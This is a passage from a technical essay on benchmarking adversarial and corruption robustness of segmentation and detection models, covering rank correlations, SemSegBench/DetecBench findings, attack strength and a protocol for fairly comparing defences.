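| E | 52% | 5 | 16% | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Every score falls by more than half, but the order barely changes.

Five models are too few to prove much. Of their 120 possible orders, 8 agree with the first ranking at least this well, so chance alone would give a ρ of 0.8 or more about once in 15 times. ρ also gives every place in the ranking equal weight. It would be 0.9 if only D and E swapped, and also if only A and B swapped. The engineer would still pick the best defence in the first case, but she would pick the wrong one in the second.

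### What SemSegBench and DetecBench measured

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, from May 2025, is the largest source of such comparisons for segmentation and detection. It covers 76 segmentation checkpoints (sets of trained weights) on four data sets and 61 detectors on two, with 6,139 evaluations in total.

Each correlation uses fewer models than these totals suggest. The main segmentation analysis uses ADE20K, for which the paper lists 25 combinations of backbone and architecture. Twelve of these are different sizes of two designs, SegFormer and InternImage. The team found only two trained detectors for PASCAL VOC, so the detection results come almost entirely from COCO.

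Two scores summarise each model's robustness. The Reliability Measure is the model's lowest mIoU or AP under any of the 20-step attacks. These were PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for segmentation models, and PGD and BIM (PGD without the random starting point) for detectors. The Generalization Ability Measure is the model's lowest mIoU or AP under any corruption at severity 3.

The paper lists 25 corruptions for detectors, but the second score uses 23. The other two imitate video compression. The team lacked the resources to run them on two of the detectors, so it left them out for every detector.

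Models can rank differently by worst-case score than by average score. Suppose one model scores 30% under 14 of 15 corruptions and 5% under the last, while another scores 15% under the same 14 and 6% under the last. The second model has the higher worst-case score, but its average is 14%, compared with 28% for the first. According to the paper, its findings are the same when it uses averages.

### Which scores go together

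The table gives the paper's descriptions of how models' scores are related. The paper uses words such as "strong" and "weak" and gives no coefficients in the text.

| Scores compared | Segmentation, ADE20K | Detection, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | no usable result | weak or none |
| Clean and attacked, ℓ2 budget | strong | – |
| Clean and corrupted | some | strong |
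| Attacked and corrupted | positive but not strong (ℓ2 only) | none |

The paper describes its correlations inconsistently. For detectors, it first reports a weak positive correlation between clean and attacked scores, but later concludes that there is none. For segmentation, it describes all the correlations as strong in the summary, except those with ℓ∞ attacks, but reports only "some" correlation between clean and corrupted scores in the detailed discussion.

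Part of any correlation between clean and attacked scores arises because the attacked score is what remains of the clean one. Suppose three models have clean scores of 40%, 45% and 50%, and an attack cuts each by a fifth. The attacked scores are 32%, 36% and 40%, which correlate perfectly with the clean scores even though no model resists the attack better than another. A mild test therefore tends to reproduce the clean ranking. Most detectors' scores under FGSM, the single-step attack, had a high positive correlation with their clean scores, but under a 20-step attack the correlation was weak at best.

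The ℓ2 attack on segmentation models was also mild. The paper gives its budget as 64, apparently on the 0–255 brightness scale. Spread evenly over a 512 by 512 pixel image, this changes each value by 0.07 on that scale. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 norm about 110 times as large. The strong correlation therefore shows that better segmentation models score higher under a slight disturbance, a weaker result than the word "reliability" might suggest.

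Even within segmentation, robustness rankings agree less well between data sets than rankings on clean images do. The team compared the same designs trained on ADE20K, which contains varied scenes, and on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. Scores on clean images correlated highly and without outliers, but scores under ℓ2 attacks and under corruptions correlated only weakly. Moving from CIFAR-10 classification to pedestrian detection is a larger change, so it could easily alter robustness rankings more.

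The choice of metric seems to matter less, at least without an attacker. On clean pictures and under two corruptions, detectors with a high overall AP also tended to have a high AP on small, medium and large objects. This was not checked under attack, where adversarially trained detectors lose far more on small objects.

### Backbones and model size

Models with transformer backbones did better under corruption in both tasks, though in detection one convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt-B, was the exception and did about as well. Under attack, transformers had only a slight advantage in detection.

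The one-stage detector TOOD was relatively robust to attacks with a Swin transformer backbone but among the least robust with a ConvNeXt backbone. This fits the earlier evidence that a detector's robustness depends more on its backbone than on its head. A ranking of detector designs is therefore hard to interpret if each design has a different backbone.

Model size had at most a moderate effect, smaller than the team expected from studies of classifiers. This may be partly because larger models need more training data. Yamada and Otani found that larger Swin backbones generally lost less accuracy under corruption after training for detection and segmentation. But Swin-Base lost more than the smaller Swin-Small when both were pretrained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet set. A version of Swin-Base pretrained on a much larger ImageNet collection lost less than Swin-Small in segmentation.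 A plot of robustness against the number of weights mixes models with very different training data, which can hide an effect of size.

### Tests that nearly every model fails

The near-total failure of the segmentation models at 8/255 is a floor effect: the test is so hard that the scores can't separate the models, and chance largely decides their order. Noise enters through the attack's random starting point and the choice of test pictures. If the true scores on two tests have a correlation r, and only one test is noisy, the measured correlation will be about

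r · √( V / (V + N) )

where V is the variance of the true scores between models on the noisy test and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a perfect correlation comes out as 0.998. If the attack squeezes that spread to 0.1 points, the same perfect correlation comes out as 0.32. The lack of a correlation at 8/255 therefore doesn't show that clean performance and robustness are unrelated, and the paper itself calls these attacks too strong for the purpose.

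Kowalczuk and colleagues tested four DINO encoders on ADE20K, one fine-tuned for robustness and three with no defence. Their clean mIoU ranged from 24% to 45%, but all four scored 1% under SegPGD.

In DetecBench, most detectors have a worst-case corruption score near zero because of 3D fog and the two kinds of 3D motion blur. The paper says that such low scores hardly allow any conclusion about a link with attack robustness, but it uses the same scores to report a strong link with clean performance. The link with clean performance is still plausible, because averages over all 23 corruptions gave the same result, and three corruptions don't dominate such an average.

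### Were the attacks equally strong for every model?

The team justifies using general-purpose attacks on detectors by saying that it wants to compare models, not measure their exact robustness. This reasoning holds only if the attacks overestimate every model's robustness by a similar amount. The benchmark's results for Mask2Former, a segmentation model, show that the amount may differ between models.

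Mask2Former doesn't produce a separate loss for each pixel, so the team couldn't run SegPGD or CosPGD on it. They used only PGD, the weakest of the three attacks, and Mask2Former appeared slightly more robust than the other models. In the main text, they cite this result as evidence that a small model can be more robust than a large one. In an appendix, they then attacked Mask2Former and a small SegFormer with 40 steps of PGD at 2/255. SegFormer kept an mIoU of 3.8% and Mask2Former only 0.35%. The team concludes that Mask2Former is harder to attack rather than more robust.

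The detection ranking may contain similar mistakes. PGD and BIM differ only in where they start, so taking the worse result of the two is hardly a stricter test than using either alone. Both maximise the detector's own loss, which differs between anchor-based detectors, anchor-free detectors and detectors with learned queries. The team saw little further damage after ten steps and took this as a sign that the attacks had converged, but an attack can also stall because its objective is poor, as PGD does on segmentation models.

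Missing results add to the uncertainty. The paper names Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO as the best detectors on clean and corrupted images and says the team lacked the computing power to attack them, but elsewhere it lists MM Grounding DINO among the detectors that stood out under attack. If both models are missing from the comparison, the remaining clean scores cover a narrower range, which usually makes a correlation look weaker.

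### Rankings of backbones across tasks

Almost all the models in SemSegBench and DetecBench were trained normally. An appendix quotes results for a few adversarially trained segmentation models from other papers, but the correlations don't include them. The benchmarks can help an engineer choose an architecture, but they don't show whether the best defence for a classifier is also the best for a detector.

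Çağatan and colleagues attacked eight normally trained ResNet-50 backbones in three tasks, so their rankings can be compared directly. The table gives each score under attack with frozen weights, followed by its rank in brackets.

| Backbone | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation mIoU | Person detection AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 40.5% (1) | 19.9% (3) | 18.5% (4) |
| BYOL | 38.9% (2) | 19.0% (6) | 17.3% (6) |
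| VICReg | 37.0% (3) | 20.5% (1=) | 14.0% (7) |
| Barlow Twins | 36.5% (4) | 20.5% (1=) | 21.9% (2) |
| Supervised | 34.5% (5) | 16.5% (8) | 18.0% (5) |
| DINO | 34.2% (6) | 18.9% (7) | 22.0% (1) |
| SwAV | 32.6% (7) | 19.2% (5) | 20.5% (3) |
| SimCLR | 32.1% (8) | 19.3% (4) | 13.1% (8) |

The rank correlation is 0.30 between ImageNet and segmentation, −0.02 between ImageNet and detection, and −0.15 between segmentation and detection. MoCoV3, which might be chosen for its ImageNet score, ranks fourth in detection.

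With eight models, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.8. The segmentation scores are also within 4 points of each other, so small errors could change their order. The attacks differed between tasks (the detectors faced a patch attack), so differences in the rankings could come from either the task or the attack.

### Rankings of defences across tasks

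Yamada and Otani came closest to ranking defences across tasks, though they tested only corruptions. They compared four backbones: an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s made more robust by training on altered images (one with ANT, the other with DeepAugment and AugMix), and Swin-T, a transformer of similar size with no defence. On ImageNet-C, the DeepAugment network lost the smallest share of its accuracy, followed by Swin-T, the ANT network and the ordinary ResNet-50.

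With frozen backbones, the ImageNet order held up well. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the losses on COCO were 18% for DeepAugment, 21% for Swin-T, 24% for ANT and 29% for the ordinary network, the same order as on ImageNet. On ADE20K, Swin-T lost slightly less than DeepAugment (17.2% against 17.8%), which lowered the rank correlation with ImageNet (ρ) to 0.8.

When the whole network was trained on the new task, the ranking changed, and Swin-T lost the least performance in both detection and segmentation, clearly less than DeepAugment. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can erase robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50, which has neither defence, lost the least.

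They also compared four versions of one defence, using ResNet-50s from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that were adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 5. The version with a budget of 0.1 lost the smallest share of its accuracy on ImageNet-C but the largest share on both COCO and ADE20K. When the best of four models becomes the worst, the rank correlation ρ can't be higher than −0.2. But the versions with larger budgets also scored lower on clean images, so they could lose a smaller share of their accuracy and still end up less accurate.

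PRIME, another defence that trains on altered pictures, can help one task and harm another. Yamada and Otani started from a backbone trained with PRIME on ImageNet, then trained on each new task with and without PRIME.

| Training on the new task | COCO, clean | COCO, corrupted | ADE20K, clean | ADE20K, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without PRIME | 36.4% | 28.3% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| With PRIME | 31.5% | 24.8% | 40.9% | 30.6% |

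PRIME raised the score on corrupted images by 2 points in segmentation and lowered it by 3.5 points in detection. Measured by the share of clean performance lost, PRIME looks slightly better even in detection (21% compared with 22% without it), because the clean score fell so much. Yamada and Otani used PRIME's ImageNet settings without tuning them, so other settings may work better for detectors.

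No published study seems to rank a sizeable set of defences under strong attacks on CIFAR or ImageNet and then rank the same defences on detection and segmentation, though one may exist. The three robust classifiers that kept their order when used as detector backbones are too few to settle the question, since three models would agree by chance one time in six. It is therefore unknown whether the best defence on CIFAR-10 would beat plain adversarial training on a detector, or whether a small benchmark could at least rule out the worst defences. A reliable answer would take many models. If ten defences gave a rank correlation of 0.6, the true value could be from about −0.1 to 0.9. Thirty defences would narrow the range to about 0.3 to 0.8, but would require training thirty robust detectors.

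## What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of robust detectors ranks their defences fairly only if the detectors differ in nothing else. Published models usually also differ in backbone, training effort and the attack used to test them. Removing these differences takes several steps, each of which prevents a particular error but has a drawback.

### Changing only the defence

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with three kinds of adversarial training, using both the usual recipe and their own for each. Their recipe starts from a robust backbone. The table gives AP50 on PASCAL VOC under A_cls, the attack on class predictions, at a strength of 8/255.

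| Adversarial training | Clean backbone | Robust backbone and new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19.0% | 32.2% |
| MTD | 18.2% | 30.8% |
| CWAT | 19.1% | 32.2% |

The choice of method changes AP50 by at most 1.4 points, while the recipe changes it by about 13. If a team had tested MTD with the recipe and plain adversarial training without it, MTD would have appeared almost 12 points better, although it scores slightly lower than plain adversarial training in both columns.

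To avoid this error, the tester gives every method the same backbone, pre-training data, image size and amount of training computation. Computation is the hardest to match, because each attack step adds another pass through the network. Croce and colleagues trained one segmentation model from a clean start for 300 epochs with two attack steps, which takes as much computation as 900 ordinary epochs. They trained another for 50 epochs with five steps, equivalent to 300 ordinary epochs. At 8/255, the 50-epoch model kept 65.3% pixel accuracy and the 300-epoch model 44.1%. Epochs alone are a poor measure of computation, so a fair report gives the total number of passes.

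Scores copied from other papers rarely allow a fair comparison. An appendix to *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) lists an mIoU of 23.0% for the DDC-AT defence under ten iterations of CosPGD, and 34.6% for Croce and colleagues' robust UPerNet under SEA. DDC-AT scores zero under SEA at the same budget, so the ratio of the listed scores, about two-thirds, overstates its relative robustness.

The scoring rules have to match too. Croce and colleagues trained an ordinary UPerNet on ADE20K with an extra class for background. Excluding background pixels from the score, as is common, gives a clean pixel accuracy of 80.2%, and including them gives 75.5%. The researchers include them because an attacker can change background pixels as easily as any others.

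This step requires retraining, so a team that adds one defence to a comparison of five has to train six models instead of one. Some defences, such as LipSSD, can't share a backbone with the rest. In that case, the tester can use the best design for each method and give them all the same total computation and the same time per image.

### Clean scores beside robust scores

A model that labels every pixel "background" ignores the image, so no attack can change its output. Background covers about 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set, so this model's pixel accuracy is about 74% under any attack. That is higher than the 71.7% that the best of Croce and colleagues' models kept under SEA at 8/255.

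The clean score distinguishes the useless model from the real one, because the useless model scores 74% on clean pictures, as it does under attack, while the real one scores 92.7%. mIoU under attack also separates them, at 3.5% for the useless model and 34.6% for the real one. Reporting both measures on clean and attacked pictures takes almost no extra work.

Clean accuracy also matters when both models are usable. A developer can usually make a model more robust, but less accurate on clean images, by training it with a larger perturbation budget. If one method is more robust and less accurate than another, the budget alone may explain the difference. The tester can check by training each method at two or three budgets and comparing the versions with similar clean accuracy.

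### Choosing budgets and severities

Undefended segmentation models should be tested at much smaller budgets than the usual 8/255. When Croce and colleagues attacked an undefended UPerNet on PASCAL VOC, its pixel accuracy fell from 93.4% on clean images to 70.0% at 0.25/255, 31.1% at 0.5/255 and 4.9% at 1/255. Budgets in this range can distinguish between undefended models, while adversarially trained models can be tested at 4/255 to 12/255. A change of 0.25/255 is a quarter of a brightness step and would be lost in an ordinary image file, which stores only whole steps. Scores at such a budget therefore measure how sensitive a model is, but are weak evidence about real attackers.

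Testing at a single budget can also rank models in the wrong order. Two of the robust UPerNets tie at 4/255 with 86.7% pixel accuracy. One was trained with a robust backbone and two attack steps, the other with a clean backbone and five steps. At 8/255 the model with the robust backbone has 50.2% accuracy and the other 65.3%, and at 12/255 they have 9.3% and 22.0%. The model with the robust backbone even has the higher mIoU at 4/255, 60.8% to 59.0%. Testing at three budgets triples the attack computation, but it shows whether the ranking changes with the budget.

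Every perturbation budget needs a stated pixel scale. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* gives an ℓ2 budget of 64 and a step size of 0.1. If both were on the same scale, twenty steps could use only 3% of the budget. The budget is more likely on a 0–255 scale and the step size on a 0–1 scale, which would make each step about 40% of the budget.

Corruptions have no common measure of strength. Fog at severity 3 may be far harder than JPEG compression at severity 3, so a fair comparison needs another rule for setting strength. One possible rule is to make corruptions equally hard for people, by showing volunteers the corrupted pictures for a fixed time and choosing the level at which they make, say, 10% more mistakes than on clean ones. This limits the test to pictures that still contain enough information to answer correctly, but it requires an experiment for every corruption and data set.

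A rule that takes less work is to set each corruption at the level that causes the same loss in a reference model. Suppose the reference detector must lose a third of its clean AP. The Faster R-CNN that Michaelis and colleagues tested in synthetic fog on Cityscapes would have to drop from 36.4% to 24.3%. It scored 25.1% at a fog density of 0.01 per metre, so the right density is slightly higher. The tester finds the matching levels of noise, blur and snow in the same way.

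Setting the strength of each corruption so that a reference model loses exactly a third of its score builds that model's weaknesses into the test. If the reference is unusually bad at noise, the noise will be too faint to test the other models much. Using the median of several reference models with different backbones reduces the problem. The reference shouldn't be ranked with the other models, because its loss is fixed by design.

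### Showing that the attack is strong enough

The tester also has to show that more effort by the attacker would hardly lower the scores. A practical procedure starts with a few hundred pictures and changes one setting at a time:

1. Double the number of iterations until the score stops falling.
2. Try several step sizes, from about a tenth of the budget to the whole budget.
3. Restart from several random points and keep the worst result for each picture.
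4. Repeat with other losses, including one that ignores answers that are already wrong.
5. Attack every output. For a detector, this means classes, positions and objectness, separately and together.
6. Add a black-box attack and an adaptive attack.

The effect of the step size depends on the number of steps. With n steps of size α, a pixel value can move by at most nα, so twenty steps of ε/40 can cover only half the budget ε. AARD appeared robust because of the opposite mistake, a step that was too large.

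Croce and colleagues found that model scores under SEA fell substantially between 50 and 300 iterations and then levelled off. But a plateau doesn't prove that an attack is strong, because an attack with a poor loss function can get stuck. A useful check is to raise the perturbation budget until any model should fail, and see whether the attack succeeds.

Croce and colleagues' comparison with ALMA prox shows the value of this check. ALMA prox is an attack that looks for the smallest change that makes a model mislabel 99% of a picture's pixels. They tested it on 160 PASCAL VOC pictures against a robust UPerNet. It failed on 77% of the pictures even with changes of 32/255 allowed, which is four times the usual budget. An attack with masked cross-entropy and fewer iterations succeeded on all of them. A tester who used only ALMA prox would have overestimated the model's robustness.

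Adaptive attacks are the most demanding check because they take a researcher's time as well as computation. For example, if a defence cleans up the picture first, the attack has to calculate gradients through the cleaning and the model together. Croce and colleagues point out that two such defences for segmentation had faced only attacks with limited budgets, although stronger tests had already defeated similar defences for classifiers. They cite *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) among those tests. A failed adaptive attack proves little because somebody else may find a better one, so developers should release their code and weights.

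A fair comparison also takes a lot of computation. SEA runs 900 iterations per picture, or about 1.3 million passes for the 1,449 PASCAL VOC validation pictures at each perturbation budget. Adversarially training the UPerNet for 50 epochs with five attack steps takes about 2.5 million. By this rough count, testing the model at three budgets takes about 1.5 times as many passes as training it.

### Keeping the test out of the training

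Developers should keep the test corruptions, and any that closely resemble them, out of the training images. If some overlap is unavoidable, testers can report results for corruptions similar to those in training separately from results for the rest.

The patch study by Zheng and colleagues makes it possible to compare familiar and unfamiliar patches. They retrained three defences on their new data set and report an average gain of 15.09 points of AP50. The gain was 9.6 points on the five kinds of patch that were in the training data and 28.7 points on the two that weren't. The larger gain on unfamiliar patches counts in the data set's favour, but it depends heavily on one defence, SAC, which had almost completely failed on one of the two before retraining. Without that case, the average gain on unfamiliar patches is 21.0 points.

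This step takes little computation, but it requires developers to list every alteration they applied to the training images, including any applied during the backbone's ImageNet pretraining.

### Combining several tests

A model that resists small perturbations may fail against patches or in fog, so a broad test produces several scores. The scores in this table are invented.

| Method | Small perturbations | Patches | Fog | Mean | Worst test |
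|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | 62% | 39% | 10% |
| B | 33% | 28% | 53% | 38% | 28% |

Method A has the better mean score, and method B has the better worst score. The mean depends on how many tests of each kind are included. If the tester adds another patch attack with the same results, A's mean drops to 31.75% and B's to 35.5%, so B wins on both measures although neither method has changed. Comparing methods by their worst score has another problem, because one extremely hard test can bring every method down to zero and hide all other differences, as 3D fog and motion blur nearly did in DetecBench.

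The mean score suits a system that has no attacker and faces known conditions at known frequencies, and it should weight each condition by how often it occurs. For a car that meets fog nine times as often as patches and never meets small perturbations, A scores 56.8% and B 50.5%. The lowest test score suits a security camera, because an intruder who can choose between attacks will choose the patch. It also suits a regulator who wants a minimum standard in every condition. None of these figures covers a pedestrian who carries a patch in fog, which would need a separate test.

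The strictest summary is the union, AutoAttack's rule that a picture counts only if the model passes every test on it. The tester has to save the result for each picture, because the three scores alone don't determine the union. B's union score could be as high as 28%, if B passes the other tests on every picture where it passes the patch test, or as low as zero, if it fails at least one test on each picture.

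The mean and the worst case also give different rankings in Zheng and colleagues' results, where the PAD defence narrowly beats NAPGuard on the mean but has a lower minimum. An attacker can choose the patch but not the engineer's detector, so she needs the minimum over attacks for her own detector, which neither summary gives. That minimum is higher with PAD if she uses RetinaNet (79.4%, against 58.8% with NAPGuard) and higher with NAPGuard if she uses Faster R-CNN (75.5%, against 67.7% with PAD).

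### Why a union is hard to define for mIoU and AP

For segmentation, counting a pixel as correct only if it survives every attack would exaggerate the damage, as in the localised tests on Cityscapes. Choosing one attack per picture, as SEA does, is fairer, but which attack lowers mIoU most depends on the other pictures.

Suppose a picture contains 20 pixels of "person". Attack X leaves 10 of them correct and creates no false ones, so the IoU is 10/20, or 50%. Attack Y leaves 12 correct and creates 10 false ones, so the IoU is 12/30, or 40%. Y does more damage on this picture alone. Suppose the other pictures contribute 50 correct pixels and a union of 980. The IoU over all the pictures is then 60/1,000, or 6.0%, with X and 62/1,010, or 6.1%, with Y, so X does more damage by this measure.

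AP has the same problem, but the engineer can avoid it by counting detected pedestrians instead. She keeps the confidence threshold at the value her car uses and counts how many pedestrians the detector finds in each picture under each attack. The total number of pedestrians never changes, so adding up the lowest count for each picture gives the exact worst result for that set of attacks. She has to count false boxes separately.

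### Seeds and confidence intervals

A robustness score varies by chance with the attack's random starting points, the training run and the choice of test pictures. Croce and colleagues ran SEA three times on their robust PASCAL VOC model, and the scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, which reflects only the variation from the starting points. If an attack's results differ between runs, the tester should keep the worst result for each picture, because an attacker can also try again.

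Results need a mean and a measure of spread over several training runs. If a team trains each of two methods three times and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the methods is about ±1.1 points. With Li and colleagues' recipe, CWAT beats plain adversarial training on SSD by 2.5 points under A_cls (27.7% against 25.2%), which would be outside that margin, but the gap of 0.8 points or less that they found with clean backbones would be within it.

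The same model under the same attack can score differently on different test pictures. The usual confidence interval formula for a percentage doesn't work for pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. For a pixel accuracy of 70% on the PASCAL VOC validation set, which has about 324 million pixels at 473 by 473, the formula gives an interval of ±0.005 points. If pixel accuracy varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correct interval is about ±1 point.

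Bootstrapping also works for AP and mIoU. The tester draws 1,449 pictures at random, with replacement, from the 1,449 in the set, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. The tester doesn't need to run the model again if the boxes or pixel counts were saved. A class that appears in only one picture will be missing from about 37% of the samples, so the tester has to decide in advance how to treat missing classes when calculating mIoU.

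To compare two models, the tester should run both on the same sample of pictures and measure the difference in their scores. Hard pictures tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation cancels out. If the two models' pixel accuracies have a correlation of 0.9 across pictures, the interval for the difference is about ±0.5 points, compared with ±1.5 if each model is tested on a separate set.

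Worst-case scores need particular care because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low. If a model's true score is 30% on each of 15 tests and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest will be about 28.3% on average. The patch study seems to have similar noise. With PAD, YOLOv3's AP50 rises from 80.2% with two patches to 81.3% with three, although an extra patch shouldn't help. PAD's mean score is only 0.2 points higher than NAPGuard's, which is much less than that 1.1-point rise.

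### Four benchmarks against the protocol

| Step | RobustBench | SEA | DetecBench | Patch study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the defence changes | No | Mostly, for robust against clean starts | No | Yes |
| Clean scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | In an appendix |
| Budgets or severities | One budget per ranking | Three per model | One budget, one severity | Several patch sizes |
| Attacks | Four, and adaptive ones from outside | Three, none black-box | Two that differ only in their starting point | 13, and adaptive ones |
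| Summary | Union over attacks | Worst attack for each picture | Worst attack and worst corruption | Mean and minimum |
| Uncertainty | One score per model | Three runs of the attack | One score per test | One score per test |

None of the four meets every requirement, partly because they have different purposes. RobustBench ranks finished models, which is fair to someone choosing a model to download but less useful for comparing defences, because the best entries also have the most data and the largest networks. Croce and colleagues aim to measure robustness "within a reasonable computational budget" and invite others to submit adaptive attacks to catch what the standard test misses. They rank models separately on corruptions and attacks, so they do not have to combine the two.

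SEA comes closest to the protocol on attack strength, though it lacks a black-box attack. DetecBench is weakest on attack strength but has the broadest coverage of detectors, testing 61 on both attacks and corruptions. Its corruption results are more trustworthy than its attack results, because corruptions don't require a search for the worst image, which can stop too early. The patch study controls its comparisons best, because it tests every defence against the same patches on the same detectors.

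### A version that most groups can afford

One objection to these requirements is that few groups could pay to meet them. DetecBench omits attacks on two of its best detectors because they required too much computing power. If only a few large laboratories could publish robustness results, there would be fewer new defences and fewer people to find mistakes in the old ones.

Several steps cost little, however: clean scores, a stated scale for every budget, a list of training alterations and bootstrapped intervals. A small group can save on the rest as follows:

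- Start from a public robust backbone and compare the new defence with plain adversarial training on that backbone, for the same number of passes.
- Attack a fixed set of 300 pictures, chosen so that every important class appears, at two budgets.
- For segmentation, use two of SEA's three losses. Masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon loss together left 72.2% pixel accuracy and 35.2% mIoU on the robust UPerNet at 8/255, while all three left 71.7% and 34.6%.
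- Test the new defence on the perturbations made against the baseline. They already exist, so this is a free check for hidden gradients, though a weak one.
- Use the 15 standard corruptions at one calibrated severity. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* supports leaving out the more expensive 3D set for ranking detectors, and its published evaluations save the cost of running ordinary baselines again.

With 300 iterations per loss, the attacks take 360,000 passes, about an eleventh of what SEA needs for the full set at three budgets. Under the same assumptions as before, the interval for a difference in pixel accuracy between two models is about ±1 point. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as a robust backbone's, but not the small differences between MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training. If two methods are within 2 points of each other, the group can report a tie or use the full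 test set and three training runs for those two alone. A defence with unusual parts still needs its own adaptive attack, whatever the group's compute budget.
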